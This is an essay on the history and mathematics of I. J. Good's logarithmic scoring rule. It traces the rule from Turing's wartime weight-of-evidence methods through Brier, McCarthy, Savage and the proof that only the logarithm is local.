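# I. J. Good's "Rational Decisions" (1952) and the origin of the logarithmic scoring rule

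## Good, Turing and the weight of evidence, 1941 to 1950

The British statistician I. J. Good (1916–2009) gave "Rational Decisions" as a lecture in September 1951 and published it as a paper in 1952. In it he proposed paying people for probability estimates by a logarithmic fee, so that they would earn the most on average by giving honest estimates. Statisticians now use the term *scoring rule* for any formula that assigns a number to a probability estimate once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is *proper* if stating your real probability gives you the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if stating any other probability gives you a worse one. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a forecaster earns, in pounds, the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes that rain has a probability of 0.7 and says so, she expects to earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 ×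 0.3, or £0.58. If she says that rain is certain, she expects to earn £0.70, so the payment encourages her to exaggerate.

By 1951 Good had worked with logarithms of probabilities for ten years. During wartime codebreaking, he had learned from the mathematician Alan Turing to use them to measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

### A pure mathematician in Hut 8

Good trained as a pure mathematician. He took his doctorate at Cambridge in 1941 under G. H. Hardy and A. S. Besicovitch and did no graduate work in statistics (Zabell 2023, *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*). On 27 May 1941 he reported to Bletchley Park, the centre of British wartime signals intelligence. He joined Hut 8, the section under Turing that attacked the German navy's version of the Enigma cipher machine, and became Turing's main statistical assistant.

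Zabell argues that Good acquired his lifelong Bayesian philosophy from Turing. A Bayesian attaches probabilities to hypotheses and revises them as evidence comes in. The approach was then deeply out of favour, after attacks by leading statisticians such as R. A. Fisher and Jerzy Neyman. But Good said in Banks (1996), *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, that before Hut 8 he had already read John Maynard Keynes on probability and some of the work of Harold Jeffreys, the Cambridge geophysicist who kept Bayesian methods alive between the wars. Zabell counts both among Good's earlier influences but calls them mathematical and philosophical rather than practical. That division of credit seems right, because Turing had a method that people could run every day on real messages. Turing did not present it as Bayesian, though he answered "I suppose so" when Good asked him one morning whether it wasn't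 really Bayes' theorem.

### Odds, factors and decibans

Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that modern editors have typeset, set out the method for newcomers. It starts from *odds*, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1 on. Evidence E then changes the odds of a hypothesis H by multiplication:

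final odds of H = initial odds of H × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

Turing called the ratio on the right the "factor" for the hypothesis, and statisticians now call it the *Bayes factor*. His example, which used made-up statistics, was to work out whether a man had died of heart failure. One man in five dies that way, so the initial odds are 1/4. The man died in bed, as do two thirds of heart-failure cases but only a quarter of other men, which gives a factor of 8/3. The man's father died of heart failure (2/5 against 1/6, a factor of 12/5), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (1/2 against 1/20, a factor of 10). The three factors multiply to 64, so the final odds are 16 to 1 in favor of heart failure.

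The *weight of evidence* is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. Turing measured it in *decibans*, taking ten times the base-10 logarithm, so a factor of 10 is worth 10 decibans and a factor of 100 is worth 20. The evidence from the dead man's bed is worth 4.3 decibans, from his father 3.8 and from his bedroom 10, for a total of 18.1. Adding the initial odds of 1/4, which are −6 decibans, gives 12.1 decibans, or again about 16 to 1 on.

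Take a hypothesis that starts much further back, at −30 decibans, and then gains 20 from one piece of evidence and 15 from another:

| Stage | Decibans | Odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | −30 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.001 |
| After the first piece (+20) | −10 | 1 to 10 | 0.09 |
| After the second piece (+15) | +5 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 |

The evidence here is very strong, with a combined factor of more than 3,000, but the hypothesis still has about one chance in four of being false. A tally in decibans makes the prior odds hard to overlook, because they are entered in the same column as the evidence.

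One deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4. In *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, Good (1979) thought that this was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that human intuition can perceive, much as a decibel is about the smallest difference in loudness that people can hear. The codebreakers spoke of a "score" or of "decibannage", and the phrase "weight of evidence" was not Turing's.

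Convenience aside, there is an argument that the measure has to be a logarithm. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, a later survey, began with two assumptions. The weight that evidence lends to a hypothesis should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. And the final probability should depend only on that weight and on the initial probability. It follows that the weight can only be a function of the Bayes factor. Good then required that weights add, as they do in the pan of a balance, with the second piece of evidence weighed in the light of the first. That leaves the logarithm, up to a choice of unit. (If the pieces are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, each can go on the balance separately, which is what Turing assumed for the dead man.)

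### Scores that clerks could add

Turing himself took logarithms to save labour. Cryptographic problems produced products of thousands of factors, many of them equal, and looking up scores in a table and adding them was far quicker than multiplying. This mattered to the team Edward Simpson led at Bletchley, which worked on a Japanese naval cipher from 1943. Simpson (2010), in *Bayes at Bletchley Park*, described his staff as "quick and accurate but not mathematically trained". The mathematicians worked out a factor for each known code group, took its logarithm, and scaled and rounded the result to a two-digit whole number in a score book. To test a guess, a clerk added up the scores, in her head or with a pencil, and compared the total with a threshold, which she could do without knowing any probability theory.

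Hut 8's version was Banburismus, which Turing had devised by early 1940. The naval Enigma used three wheels chosen from eight, which gave 336 possible wheel orders, too many for the machines that tested them at the time. Banburismus could identify the right-hand wheel and so cut the number to 42. The staff needed pairs of messages that the Germans had enciphered on the same settings for part of their length. They punched the messages into long paper sheets printed in Banbury, slid one sheet over another above a light, and counted the places where the holes coincided.

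Two letters match by chance once in 26 times. In German naval text at the correct alignment they match about once in 17. Each match therefore gives a factor of 26/17, or 1.53, in favour of the alignment, and each failure to match gives a factor of 0.979. Simpson works through an overlap of 32 letters with 7 matches. The combined factor is 11.5, or 10.6 decibans. But there were 50 possible alignments, so the initial odds were 1 to 49, and they rise only to 1 to 4.3. An alignment with nearly six times as many matches as chance would produce is still probably the wrong one. (Turing's working system was sharper than this, since it gave extra credit for runs of several matching letters.)

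Good's first contribution was to simplify the arithmetic. When he arrived, the staff were recording scores to a tenth of a deciban, such as 3.6. He proposed counting in half-decibans and rounding to whole numbers, which turned most scores into single digits. He calculated that the rounding would lose little information. He told Banks that the change must have saved half the time spent on Banburismus.

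In September 1943 Good moved to Max Newman's section, which attacked the German army's teleprinter cipher, and there Bayesian reasoning corrected a more serious error. The section had to pick the right setting of two wheels from 1,271 candidates. Sometimes one candidate scored four standard deviations above average, which happens by chance once in 30,000 trials. The staff divided 30,000 by 1,271 and put the odds that the setting was correct at about 23 to 1. The section's history, which Good helped to write in 1945, gives the true odds as more like 3 to 1. Zabell checked this with a simulation of 1,000 trials on typical figures and got 2.97 to 1. The staff had therefore put the probability at 0.96 when it was about 0.75, and they persisted with messages that they should have doubted. The history dates the mistake to before the deciban arrived from Hut 8, and Zabell believes that Good brought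 it.

### Two results about averages

Before anyone had run Banburismus, Turing calculated the weight of evidence it could be expected to yield, because he wanted to know how well it would work. Good credits him with two general results from this period.

The first is that the expected weight of evidence in favour of a true hypothesis is never negative. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, … under the true hypothesis and q₁, q₂, … under a rival, then

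Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≥ 0

The expected weight of evidence in favour of a true hypothesis is never negative. Statisticians now usually call this expected weight the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the same inequality explains why Good's logarithmic fee encourages forecasters to state their actual probabilities. The second result, that the expected Bayes factor against a true hypothesis is exactly one, looks odd beside the first.

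Good's example of a die shows that the two are compatible. He compares a fair die with a loaded one that gives a six a third of the time. A six is a factor of 2 in favour of loading, and any other throw is a factor of 4/5. If the die is in fact fair, the average factor for loading is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5, which is 1. In decibans, though, the five throws in six that are not sixes each give about 0.97 in favour of fairness, and the one in six that is a six gives 3.01 against it. The average is about 0.3 decibans per throw in favour of fairness.

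Turing also studied how much the weight of evidence from a single experiment can differ from the average. Assuming that weights of evidence follow a normal distribution, he found that they vary widely. In Good's example, an experiment expected to yield 16 decibans (a factor of 40) has a one-in-six chance of yielding less than 4 decibans (a factor of 2.5).

Good is the source for these attributions. He credited Turing with applying the inequality to inference but did not claim that the mathematics was new. The physicist J. Willard Gibbs had used the inequality in statistical mechanics in 1902.

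The logarithm of the factor also had a precedent. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce used it in an 1878 paper on induction and called it weight of evidence. According to Good, Turing did not know this. It is less clear how closely Peirce anticipated the idea. In the draft of his later survey, Good wrote that a mistake had kept Peirce from the correct definition. He then said he would amend the remark, and noted that the philosopher Isaac Levi also saw a mistake in Peirce, but a different one. Peirce also treated only the case in which the hypothesis starts at even odds. Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys had published the formula for updating odds in a 1921 paper. Turing's contribution was to give the quantity a unit and organize the work of an office around it.

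### The 1950 book and its disguise

Good wrote the first draft of *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* in 1946, when he was a lecturer at Manchester. Turing, Newman and Donald Michie, a close colleague from Newman's section, read it, and Turing (1946) commented on the manuscript in a surviving letter from October that year. Cambridge University Press turned the book down. Good was discouraged and left it alone for months, until Michie persuaded him to take a train from London to Manchester to fetch the manuscript. Charles Griffin published it in 1950.

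The book argues for a subjective, Bayesian view of probability and is strongly practical. Its sixth chapter, "Weighing evidence", is about the logarithm of the Bayes factor. Good credited Turing with the idea but could not say where it had been used. The word "deciban" would have led readers back to Banbury, so he wrote that Turing had suggested borrowing bels and decibels from acoustics and electrical engineering. Zabell finds the same care in the book's treatment of sequential analysis, the practice of weighing evidence as it arrives and stopping when there is enough. Abraham Wald and George Barnard had developed it independently of Turing, and Good could cite their published work. He added only that the technique was clearly not restricted to the quality control of goods.

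Good worked from 1948 to 1959 at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the successor to Bletchley Park, and secrecy was still a condition of his employment when he gave the lecture that became "Rational Decisions". He was therefore not free to cite the work on naval Enigma in answer to the common complaint that Bayesian methods had no real practical application. Zabell saw an audience member put a hostile question of this kind to Good at a conference in 1971.

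In a lecture in April 1976, Good said publicly for the first time that he had worked at Bletchley, but he spoke about the computers and left out the codebreaking methods. In his 1979 article he named the deciban, the expectation results and Banburismus, which he described only as "an important classified process". GCHQ had withheld Turing's wartime papers on probability because they were still sensitive, according to the National Archives, which now hold them. The paper with the example of the dead man and his ground-floor bedroom became public in 2012, three years after Good's death.

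## The 1952 paper and its argument for a logarithmic fee

### An unfashionable lecture

Good spoke on 22 September 1951, at a weekend conference of the Royal Statistical Society in Cambridge. The methods of Fisher and of Neyman and Egon Pearson then dominated British statistics. Abraham Wald's theory of statistical decisions, published in 1950, was gaining popularity in the United States, but in Britain only theoreticians had begun to notice it. Few people read Jeffreys, and hardly anyone knew of Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who treated probability as personal belief. The American L. J. Savage did not publish his own subjective theory until 1954.

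Dennis Lindley, later a leading British Bayesian, was a junior member of the Cambridge teaching staff when he gave a paper at the same conference. Decades afterwards he remembered the Masonic Hall where they met, but none of the talks. The heterodoxy of Good's 1950 book had not impressed him, and he supposed that the lecture had not either. By then he thought this attitude quite wrong, and he regarded the paper as a precursor of later Bayesian work, full of original ideas that Good often mentioned only briefly. He saw the book as mainly about rational thinking and the lecture as about rational action.

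The printed version fills eight pages of the society's journal, according to Virginia Tech's *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (2003). According to the summary of *Rational Decisions*, reprinted in 1992, Good begins with how probability relates to rational behaviour, then suggests a way to encourage accurate probability estimates, mentions a connection with information theory, and ends with Wald.

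### The adviser and the firm

Good reprinted the paper as the first chapter of a 1983 collection. *Good Thinking* (2025), a set of reading notes on that collection from the blog What I Just Read, goes through the paper's argument. Good took the theory of probability for granted and added the principle that a rational person maximises expected utility, which he called "the only fundamental principle of rational behavior". Utility measures how much someone values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He applied the principle to a person's whole future, giving less weight to later years according to life expectancy. One consequence is that as people get older, using what they know becomes more important than learning more.

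Good then listed complications. Calculation takes time, so in an emergency a quick random decision is better than none. Insurance can be worth buying for peace of mind, even for someone who thinks the worry irrational. And private utilities can differ from public ones, a problem the fee is meant to address.

Good's example was an adviser who recommends that a firm adopt an invention. If the invention fails, the adviser gets the blame, so he may be tempted to advise against the firm's interests. Suppose, using invented figures, that the invention costs £1 million to adopt and brings in £5 million if it works, and that the adviser gives it a 0.4 probability of working. The firm's expected gain is £1 million (0.4 × £5 million, less the cost). But the adviser has a 60% chance of being blamed for a failure, so he may advise against adopting it.

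Good proposed that the firm should ask the adviser only for his probabilities, then make the decision and take responsibility for it. He concluded that "leaders of industry should become more probability conscious". His proposal removes one temptation, but it leaves the firm dependent on a number that it can't check directly. A cautious adviser could still protect himself by giving a probability of 0.1 when he believes it is 0.4. The firm therefore needs a payment that gives him an incentive to say what he believes.

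### The form of the fee

The obvious payment, one proportional to the probability that the adviser gave to what happened, fails for the same reason as in the rain example. If he believes p and states x, his average payment is proportional to px + (1 − p)(1 − x). The graph of this against x is a straight line, so he can always maximize his average payment by reporting a certainty to the firm, either x = 0 or x = 1.

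Good used a logarithm instead. Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013), in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, who used the fee to check statistical models for educational testing, give it as

log(bx) if the event occurs, and log(b(1 − x)) if it does not,

where x is the stated probability and b is a constant. The firm can multiply both amounts by any positive sum of money. A negative fee means that the adviser pays the firm.

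The constant b sets the level of the fee without affecting the incentive. Since log(bx) is log b + log x, raising b adds the same amount to the payment whatever the adviser says and whatever happens. Williamson and colleagues explain that b is meant to prevent a forecaster from making a long-run profit just by quoting the average frequency of the event. They set b equal to −Σ xⱼ log xⱼ, where the xⱼ are the long-run frequencies of the possible outcomes. This sum is the *entropy* of the outcomes, a measure of how uncertain they are.

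That formula seems to have lost a logarithm. A forecaster who always quotes the frequencies earns an average of Σ xⱼ log(bxⱼ), which is log b minus the entropy. For this to be zero, log b must equal the entropy:

log b = −Σ xⱼ log xⱼ

If the event happens half the time and the logarithms are to base 2, the entropy is 1 and b is 2. In the other version, b would be 1, and a forecaster who quoted the average would lose one unit every time.

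The choice of b matters more when the event is rare. Suppose it rains on one day in five. The entropy is 0.722, so b should be about 1.65. A forecaster who gives a 0.2 probability of rain every day then earns 0.4 on each dry day and loses 1.6 on each wet one, for an average of zero. If the firm had kept b at 2, it would pay him an average of 0.278 a day for knowing only how often it rains.

### Why honesty pays

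Suppose the adviser believes p and states x. His expected fee is

E(x) = p log(bx) + (1 − p) log(b(1 − x))

With natural logarithms, the slope of this expression is p/x − (1 − p)/(1 − x). It is zero only when p(1 − x) = (1 − p)x, that is, when x = p. The second derivative, −p/x² − (1 − p)/(1 − x)², is always negative, so x = p is the only maximum. The fee is therefore strictly proper. Changing the base of the logarithms only multiplies the slope by a positive constant, and b does not appear in the slope, so neither affects this result.

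A second proof uses the result that Turing needed for Banburismus. The adviser's expected loss from stating x instead of p is

E(p) − E(x) = p log(p/x) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − x))

This is the expected weight of evidence for p against x when p is true, and it is never negative. The reason is that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only when t = 1. Apply this to x/p and to (1 − x)/(1 − p):

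p ln(x/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) ≤ (x − p) + ((1 − x) − (1 − p)) = 0

Reversing the signs gives the result. The loss is zero only if both ratios are 1, which means x = p. Unlike the calculus proof, this one barely changes when there are more than two outcomes, and it gives the size of the loss from each departure from honesty.

The table shows the fees for an adviser who believes 0.8, with b = 2 and logarithms to base 2:

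| Stated probability | Fee if the event occurs | Fee if it does not | Average fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.379 | −0.515 | 0.200 |
| 0.80 | 0.678 | −1.322 | 0.278 |
| 0.95 | 0.926 | −3.322 | 0.076 |
| 0.99 | 0.986 | −5.644 | −0.340 |

At £100 a unit, the adviser earns £27.80 on average if he is honest. He earns nothing for saying 0.5, which seems reasonable, since the firm could have worked that out by itself. Exaggerating by 0.15 reduces his average fee by more than twice as much as understating by 0.15. If he says 0.99, he does worse on average than if he had claimed to know nothing, although he is right that the event is likely. If he says 1 and the event doesn't occur, the fee is minus infinity.

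Both proofs assume that the adviser tries to maximise his average payment in money, which isn't true of people who dislike risk. They also assume that he has no other interest in the outcome. An adviser who holds shares in the invention may profit overall by losing a little on the fee.

Good's own example raises a further difficulty, because the firm acts on the estimate. With the figures above, it should adopt the invention only if the probability of success is more than 0.2. Suppose the adviser believes 0.15. If he says so, the firm turns the invention down, never learns whether it would have worked, and so has no basis for a fee. If he says 0.21, the firm adopts it, and he can expect to earn 0.373 while the firm can expect to lose £250,000. The fee works as intended when the outcome will become known whatever the firm decides, as with the weather. For an invention it turns down, the firm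 would need some other way to learn whether it would have worked.

### Information and weight of evidence

The connection with information theory was topical because the American engineer Claude Shannon had founded the subject only in 1948. He measured information in bits, using logarithms to base 2. An efficient code uses −log₂ x bits to announce an outcome to which it assigns probability x, so announcing the result of a fair coin toss takes one bit. With b = 2, the fee is 1 + log₂ x, which is the number of bits saved by using a code based on the adviser's probabilities rather than one designed for a fair coin.

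An adviser who correctly puts the probability at 0.8 saves 0.678 bits when the event occurs and wastes 1.322 when it doesn't. His average saving is 0.278 bits, which is one bit minus the remaining entropy of 0.722. So the firm is paying for the amount of information in Shannon's sense, whereas the value of that information to the firm depends on the decision it faces. If the firm will adopt the invention at any probability above 0.2, moving from 0.8 to 0.9 does not change its decision.

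The fee is also closely related to the scores that Good had helped to add up in Hut 8. Suppose two forecasters state probabilities x and y for the same event. If it occurs, the difference between their fees is log(bx) − log(by), or log(x/y). If it does not, the difference is log((1 − x)/(1 − y)), and b cancels again. Each difference is the logarithm of a Bayes factor with the forecasters as rival hypotheses, which is the weight of evidence for one forecaster's probabilities against the other's.

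Take forecasts of 0.8 and 0.5. If the event occurs, the first forecaster gains 2.0 decibans on the second. If it doesn't, she loses 4.0. Now let them make the same forecasts for 20 events. If 16 occur, she finishes 16.7 decibans ahead, a factor of about 47 in her favour. If 12 occur, she finishes 7.3 behind, a factor of about 5 against her, even though most of the events she called likely did happen. She needs about two thirds of them to occur to break even. (The factors multiply in this way provided that each forecast takes account of the results so far.)

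As with the codebreakers' alignments, the score is only the evidence and must be combined with the prior odds. One bad week does not make a forecaster with a long good record the less credible of the two. A big lead also does not show that the leader's probabilities are right, since the other forecaster may just be worse.

In his summary of the 1952 paper, Good names information theory as the connection and does not mention weight of evidence. But his 1950 book had a chapter on weight of evidence, so a reader of both works could have derived the identity. He returned to the subject in a 1970 lecture, "Information, rewards, and quasi-utilities". He used the term *quasi-utility* for a quantity, such as weight of evidence, that people maximise when they can't state their utilities precisely enough.

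### Wald's theory and the need for probabilities

The last part of the paper concerns Wald's theory, which treats statistics as choosing rules for action. A rule specifies, for any possible data, whether to stop or collect more, and what to do after stopping. It may also require a random choice. Good remarked that these options come close to classifying the decisions of ordinary life, in which people make up their minds, look for more evidence or deliberately toss a mental coin, and he could think of no other kind of decision.

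Good disagreed with Wald about the *minimax* principle, which is to choose the rule whose worst expected loss is smallest. The firm with the £1 million invention could lose the million by adopting it but would lose nothing by refusing, so under minimax it should refuse, even if the invention is 99% likely to work.

The answer changes if the firm counts a missed opportunity as a loss. Refusing a good invention then costs £4 million and adopting a bad one costs £1 million. Under minimax, the firm should now use a random device to adopt the invention with probability 0.8, which limits the expected loss to £800,000 whether the invention is good or bad. This is less absurd, but the rule still doesn't use the adviser's estimate, so someone who follows minimax has no reason to pay for a probability.

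Good called minimax solutions prudent rather than rational. He thought them useful in games against an opponent believed to be skilful, or when there is no time to work out anything better. He also allowed for the wish to avoid too large a chance of a heavy loss, as in poker. For business decisions in general he favoured maximizing expected utility, which requires a firm to have honest probability estimates. In 1953 he presented the argument to economists in a talk to the British Association that Virginia Tech's list describes as similar to "Rational Decisions".

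### Was Good first?

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, published a strictly proper scoring rule before Good did. In January 1950 he proposed judging weather forecasts by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0. Brier added up the squares for every category, so his score for a forecast of rain or no rain is twice the one now in common use. He worried, much as Good did, that the existing scores tempted forecasters to aim for a good score instead of giving their best judgement.

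Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who believes p and states x can expect a score of

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The first term on the right is out of her control, and the second is smallest when x = p, so honesty is again the unique best policy. If she believes 0.8, saying 0.95 and saying 0.65 are equally bad under the Brier score, since each adds 0.0225 to her expected score. Under Good's fee, she loses much more on average by saying 0.95 than by saying 0.65. The worst possible Brier score for a single forecast is 1, whereas Good's fee has no lower limit.

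Good can claim the logarithmic rule and its use as a payment to an expert. He may have had the idea much earlier. In the 1983 collection, he noted that the paper resembled a game of guessing the time, involving logarithms, that he had invented at 13, around 1930. But a resemblance noted half a century later is weak evidence of what he understood at the time.

Good's remarks in the discussion of a 1950 Royal Statistical Society symposium on ranking methods are a more substantial possible precursor. Later literature on fees for probability estimates cites them, on page 188 of the published proceedings, next to the 1952 paper. The citation suggests that the remarks are relevant but does not establish that they contain a logarithmic payment. Even if they do, Brier's January 1950 article probably still presented a proper rule first. It is safer to date Good's fee to the Cambridge lecture of September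 1951.

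## The search for what makes the logarithm special, 1953 to 1979

Brier's score and Good's fee both reward honesty, so honesty alone is no reason to prefer the logarithm. Over the next 25 years, other writers found that infinitely many rules are proper, and that only the logarithmic rule meets a further condition when there are three or more possible outcomes.

### Selling the business to the weatherman

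The American computer scientist John McCarthy published "Measures of the value of information" in 1956, and Claude Shannon placed it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that he had started from Good's problem of how to pay a weatherman so that he states his real probabilities. Observations take money or effort, and McCarthy also wanted the weatherman to make exactly those his employer would make if the money and effort were her own. McCarthy's solution was for the employer to sell the weatherman the business and make a fair side bet with him on the weather, at the probabilities that held before he made any observations.

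In an invented example, a stallholder makes £400 if she opens on a dry day, loses £100 if she opens on a wet one and makes nothing if she stays shut. The chance of a dry day is 0.4, so without a forecast she should open, and she expects to make £100. She sells the day's business to the weatherman for that sum. In the side bet, he pays her £300 if it is dry and she pays him £200 if it is wet, which is fair at 0.4. If he learns nothing and opens the stall, he breaks even in either weather. If he learns for certain what the weather will be, he still breaks even on dry days, but on wet days he stays shut and makes £100. His average gain is £60, which is also the most the stallholder should have paid for a perfect forecast.

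The arrangement gives the weatherman the right incentive to work, but it doesn't reward him for precise probabilities, since he only needs to know whether the chance of a dry day is above 0.2. As a scoring rule, it is proper but not strictly proper.

### One formula for every proper rule

Let G(p) be the average earnings of someone who believes p and acts on it. For the stall, before the price and the side bet, G(p) is £0 or £(500p − 100), whichever is larger. Its graph is flat up to 0.2 and then rises in a straight line. This makes G *convex*, meaning that a straight line joining any two points on the graph never passes below the graph.

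McCarthy stated, without giving a proof, that proper rules correspond to convex functions. Arlo Hendrickson and Robert Buehler published a full proof in 1971, and Savage developed the theory in the same year. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a rigorous modern version. If a forecaster states the probabilities p = (p₁, p₂, …) and outcome i occurs, her score is

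S(p, i) = G(p) − Σⱼ pⱼGⱼ′(p) + Gᵢ′(p)

Here Gⱼ′ is the slope of G as pⱼ changes. The rule is proper if and only if G is convex, and strictly proper if and only if G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches like those in the stallholder's graph.

With two outcomes, the formula can be pictured as a curve and its tangents. The curve shows the average fee of an honest forecaster who believes the probability is p. If she states x, her average fee is the height at p of the tangent drawn at x. Tangents to a convex curve never rise above it, and the tangent drawn at p meets the curve there, so she can't do better than to state p. For the adviser who believed 0.8, the average fee for honesty is the height of the curve at 0.8, and the smaller fee for saying 0.95 is the height at 0.8 of the tangent drawn at 0.95.

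The logarithmic and quadratic scores come from two different choices of G:

| Score | G(p) | Gᵢ′(p) | S(p, i) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic | Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ | ln pᵢ + 1 | ln pᵢ |
| Quadratic | Σ pⱼ² − 1 | 2pᵢ | 2pᵢ − Σ pⱼ² − 1 |

The quadratic score in the last column is Brier's with the sign reversed. Any other strictly convex function gives another strictly proper rule, so an employer who wants honest answers still needs another reason to choose one rule over the rest.

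### Savage's experts

Savage's paper, "Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations", appeared in December 1971, a month after his death. It drew on at least ten years of discussion with de Finetti. The first nine sections are mathematical, and the tenth is about practice. Sono (2006) quotes much of the tenth section in a Japanese commentary, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*. Savage admitted that he had done no practical work in the area, but he wanted criteria for choosing among what he called "the plethora of proper scoring rules".

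Savage saw that a company drilling for oil on a geologist's advice faces the same difficulty as Good's firm, since nobody can score a forecast about a well that the company never drills. He thought that giving the expert a share of the business might solve this, a solution close to McCarthy's.

The size of the payments was another problem. Large stakes make an expert think hard, but they also tempt him to distort his answers if he dislikes risk. Savage hoped that small or even symbolic payments, on top of an ordinary salary, would be enough. For events with odds of a million to one or longer, he thought no serious cash incentive could work.

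He also imagined a "perfect fool", who always gives a very small probability to what actually happens and to nothing else. Such a man would be as useful as someone omniscient, because the outcome he called very unlikely would always be the one that happened. Good's fee would still ruin him, because a scoring rule measures how good the stated probabilities are when taken at face value. A client who has learned an expert's habits may do better by correcting the expert's probabilities. But Savage warned that if the expert suspects this, he may start to adjust his answers too.

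### Why only the logarithm is local

*Locality* is the condition that singles out the logarithm. It requires the score to depend only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. McCutcheon illustrates its appeal with an example in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*. Someone tosses a possibly biased coin and, if it lands tails, rolls a possibly biased die. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy gives 0.1 to tails followed by a six and 0.2 to tails followed by another number, while Beatrice gives each of these 0.15. The coin lands heads, so the die isn't rolled. Amy's Brier score is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135. Amy's is worse only because of how she divided the remaining 0.3 between the two tails outcomes. Their logarithmic scores are the same because both gave heads 0.7.

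The theorem applies when there are at least three possible outcomes and a rule pays f(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred and f is a smooth function. If the rule is strictly proper, then f(q) = k ln q + c, where k is a positive constant and c is any constant.

To prove it, take a forecaster who believes p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and suppose that she moves a tiny amount ε of stated probability from the second outcome to the first. Starting from an honest report, this changes her expected score by about

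ε(p₁f′(p₁) − p₂f′(p₂))

If honesty is the best policy, she can't gain by moving probability in either direction, so the bracket must be zero:

p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂)

This has to hold for every pair of positive probabilities that add up to less than 1, since the remaining outcomes can take up the rest. If x and y add up to 1 or more, each can be compared with a z small enough that x + z and y + z are both below 1. So xf′(x) has the same value, k, for every x between 0 and 1. Then f′(x) = k/x, and integrating gives f(x) = k ln x + c. The constant k must be positive, because a negative k would give the honest forecast the lowest expected score, and a zero k would give every forecast the same score.

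With only two outcomes, the second probability has to be 1 − p, and the condition becomes

pf′(p) = (1 − p)f′(1 − p)

This equation connects each probability only with its complement, so many functions satisfy it. One is the Brier score's f(x) = −(1 − x)², for which both sides equal 2p(1 − p). Locality excludes nothing with only two outcomes, because the probability of rain already fixes the probability of no rain. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the logarithm for Good's adviser, whose invention either works or fails.

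The same function no longer encourages honesty when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose a forecaster believes the probabilities of three outcomes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and receives a penalty of (1 − q)², where q is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she reports her beliefs honestly, her expected penalty is 0.400. If she reports 0.613, 0.355 and 0.032 instead, it falls to 0.387. Brier's full score prevents this by also counting the probabilities of the outcomes that did not occur, so it is not local.

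McCutcheon credits the theorem to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who published it in 1966 in work on scoring students' answers, and he shows that it holds even without assuming smoothness. The question may have come up earlier. McCarthy said in his letter that the mathematician Andrew Gleason had found an error in the 1956 paper that affected the case of only two possible weather outcomes, but that he himself had lost interest by then and never understood exactly what was wrong. The locality theorem fails in the same case, so McCarthy may have claimed that the logarithm was unique and overlooked the exception. That is a guess, so 1966 is the safer date for a proof.

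### Information as a utility

Locality also matters to anyone who uses a scoring rule both to keep forecasters honest and to judge them. The decision theorist Robert Winkler showed that these two uses conflict for every payoff function except the logarithmic one. This is probably because the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores measures the weight of evidence for one against the other, and that weight also depends only on the probabilities they gave to what happened.

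In 1979 the Spanish statistician José-Miguel Bernardo applied locality to scientific reporting, in a paper called "Expected Information as Expected Utility". Statisticians often treated inference, which means saying what the data show, as separate from deciding what to do. Bernardo treated a scientist's report as a decision in which the possible actions are the probability distributions that she could publish. If her utility rewards honesty and depends only on the probability she gave to the truth, it has to be logarithmic. If an experiment moves her from a distribution p to a distribution r, the expected gain in utility, judged by r, is

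Σ rᵢ log(rᵢ/pᵢ)

This is Turing's expected weight of evidence again. Its average over the possible results of the experiment is the information, in Shannon's sense, that the experiment is expected to provide. Bernardo's argument gives a reason for maximising information when the only purpose is to report the truth, but it depends on accepting locality.

### Good's later papers on fees

Good came back to the fee several times. His 1953 talk to the British Association became a chapter of *Uncertainty and Business Decisions*, under the title "The appropriate mathematical tools for describing and measuring uncertainty". At 17 pages, it was twice as long as "Rational Decisions". He also looked beyond the logarithm. In 1970, discussing a paper by Buehler at a conference in Waterloo, Ontario, he wrote about "pseudospherical" fees, which pay

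qᵢᵃ⁻¹ / (Σ qⱼᵃ)^((a − 1)/a)

where a is any number greater than 1. All of them are strictly proper, and after rescaling they approach the logarithmic fee as a approaches 1.

In September of that year, he gave the lecture on quasi-utilities to the Econometric Society in Cambridge, and he published a revised version in 1973. According to Virginia Tech's *Subject Index of the Good Thinking Bibliography* (2003), it covered incentives for accuracy, the utility of a distribution and the link between fees and weight of evidence, and it kept the forecaster separate from the person who values the outcomes. He had recommended the same division of labour to the firm in 1951.

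Economists valued information differently. Jacob Marschak, who wrote on the subject in 1960 and 1971, held that information is worth whatever it adds to the payoff from a decision. The stallholder's perfect forecast carries 0.971 bits and is worth £60. If her profits and losses were a tenth as large, the forecast would still carry 0.971 bits but would be worth £6.

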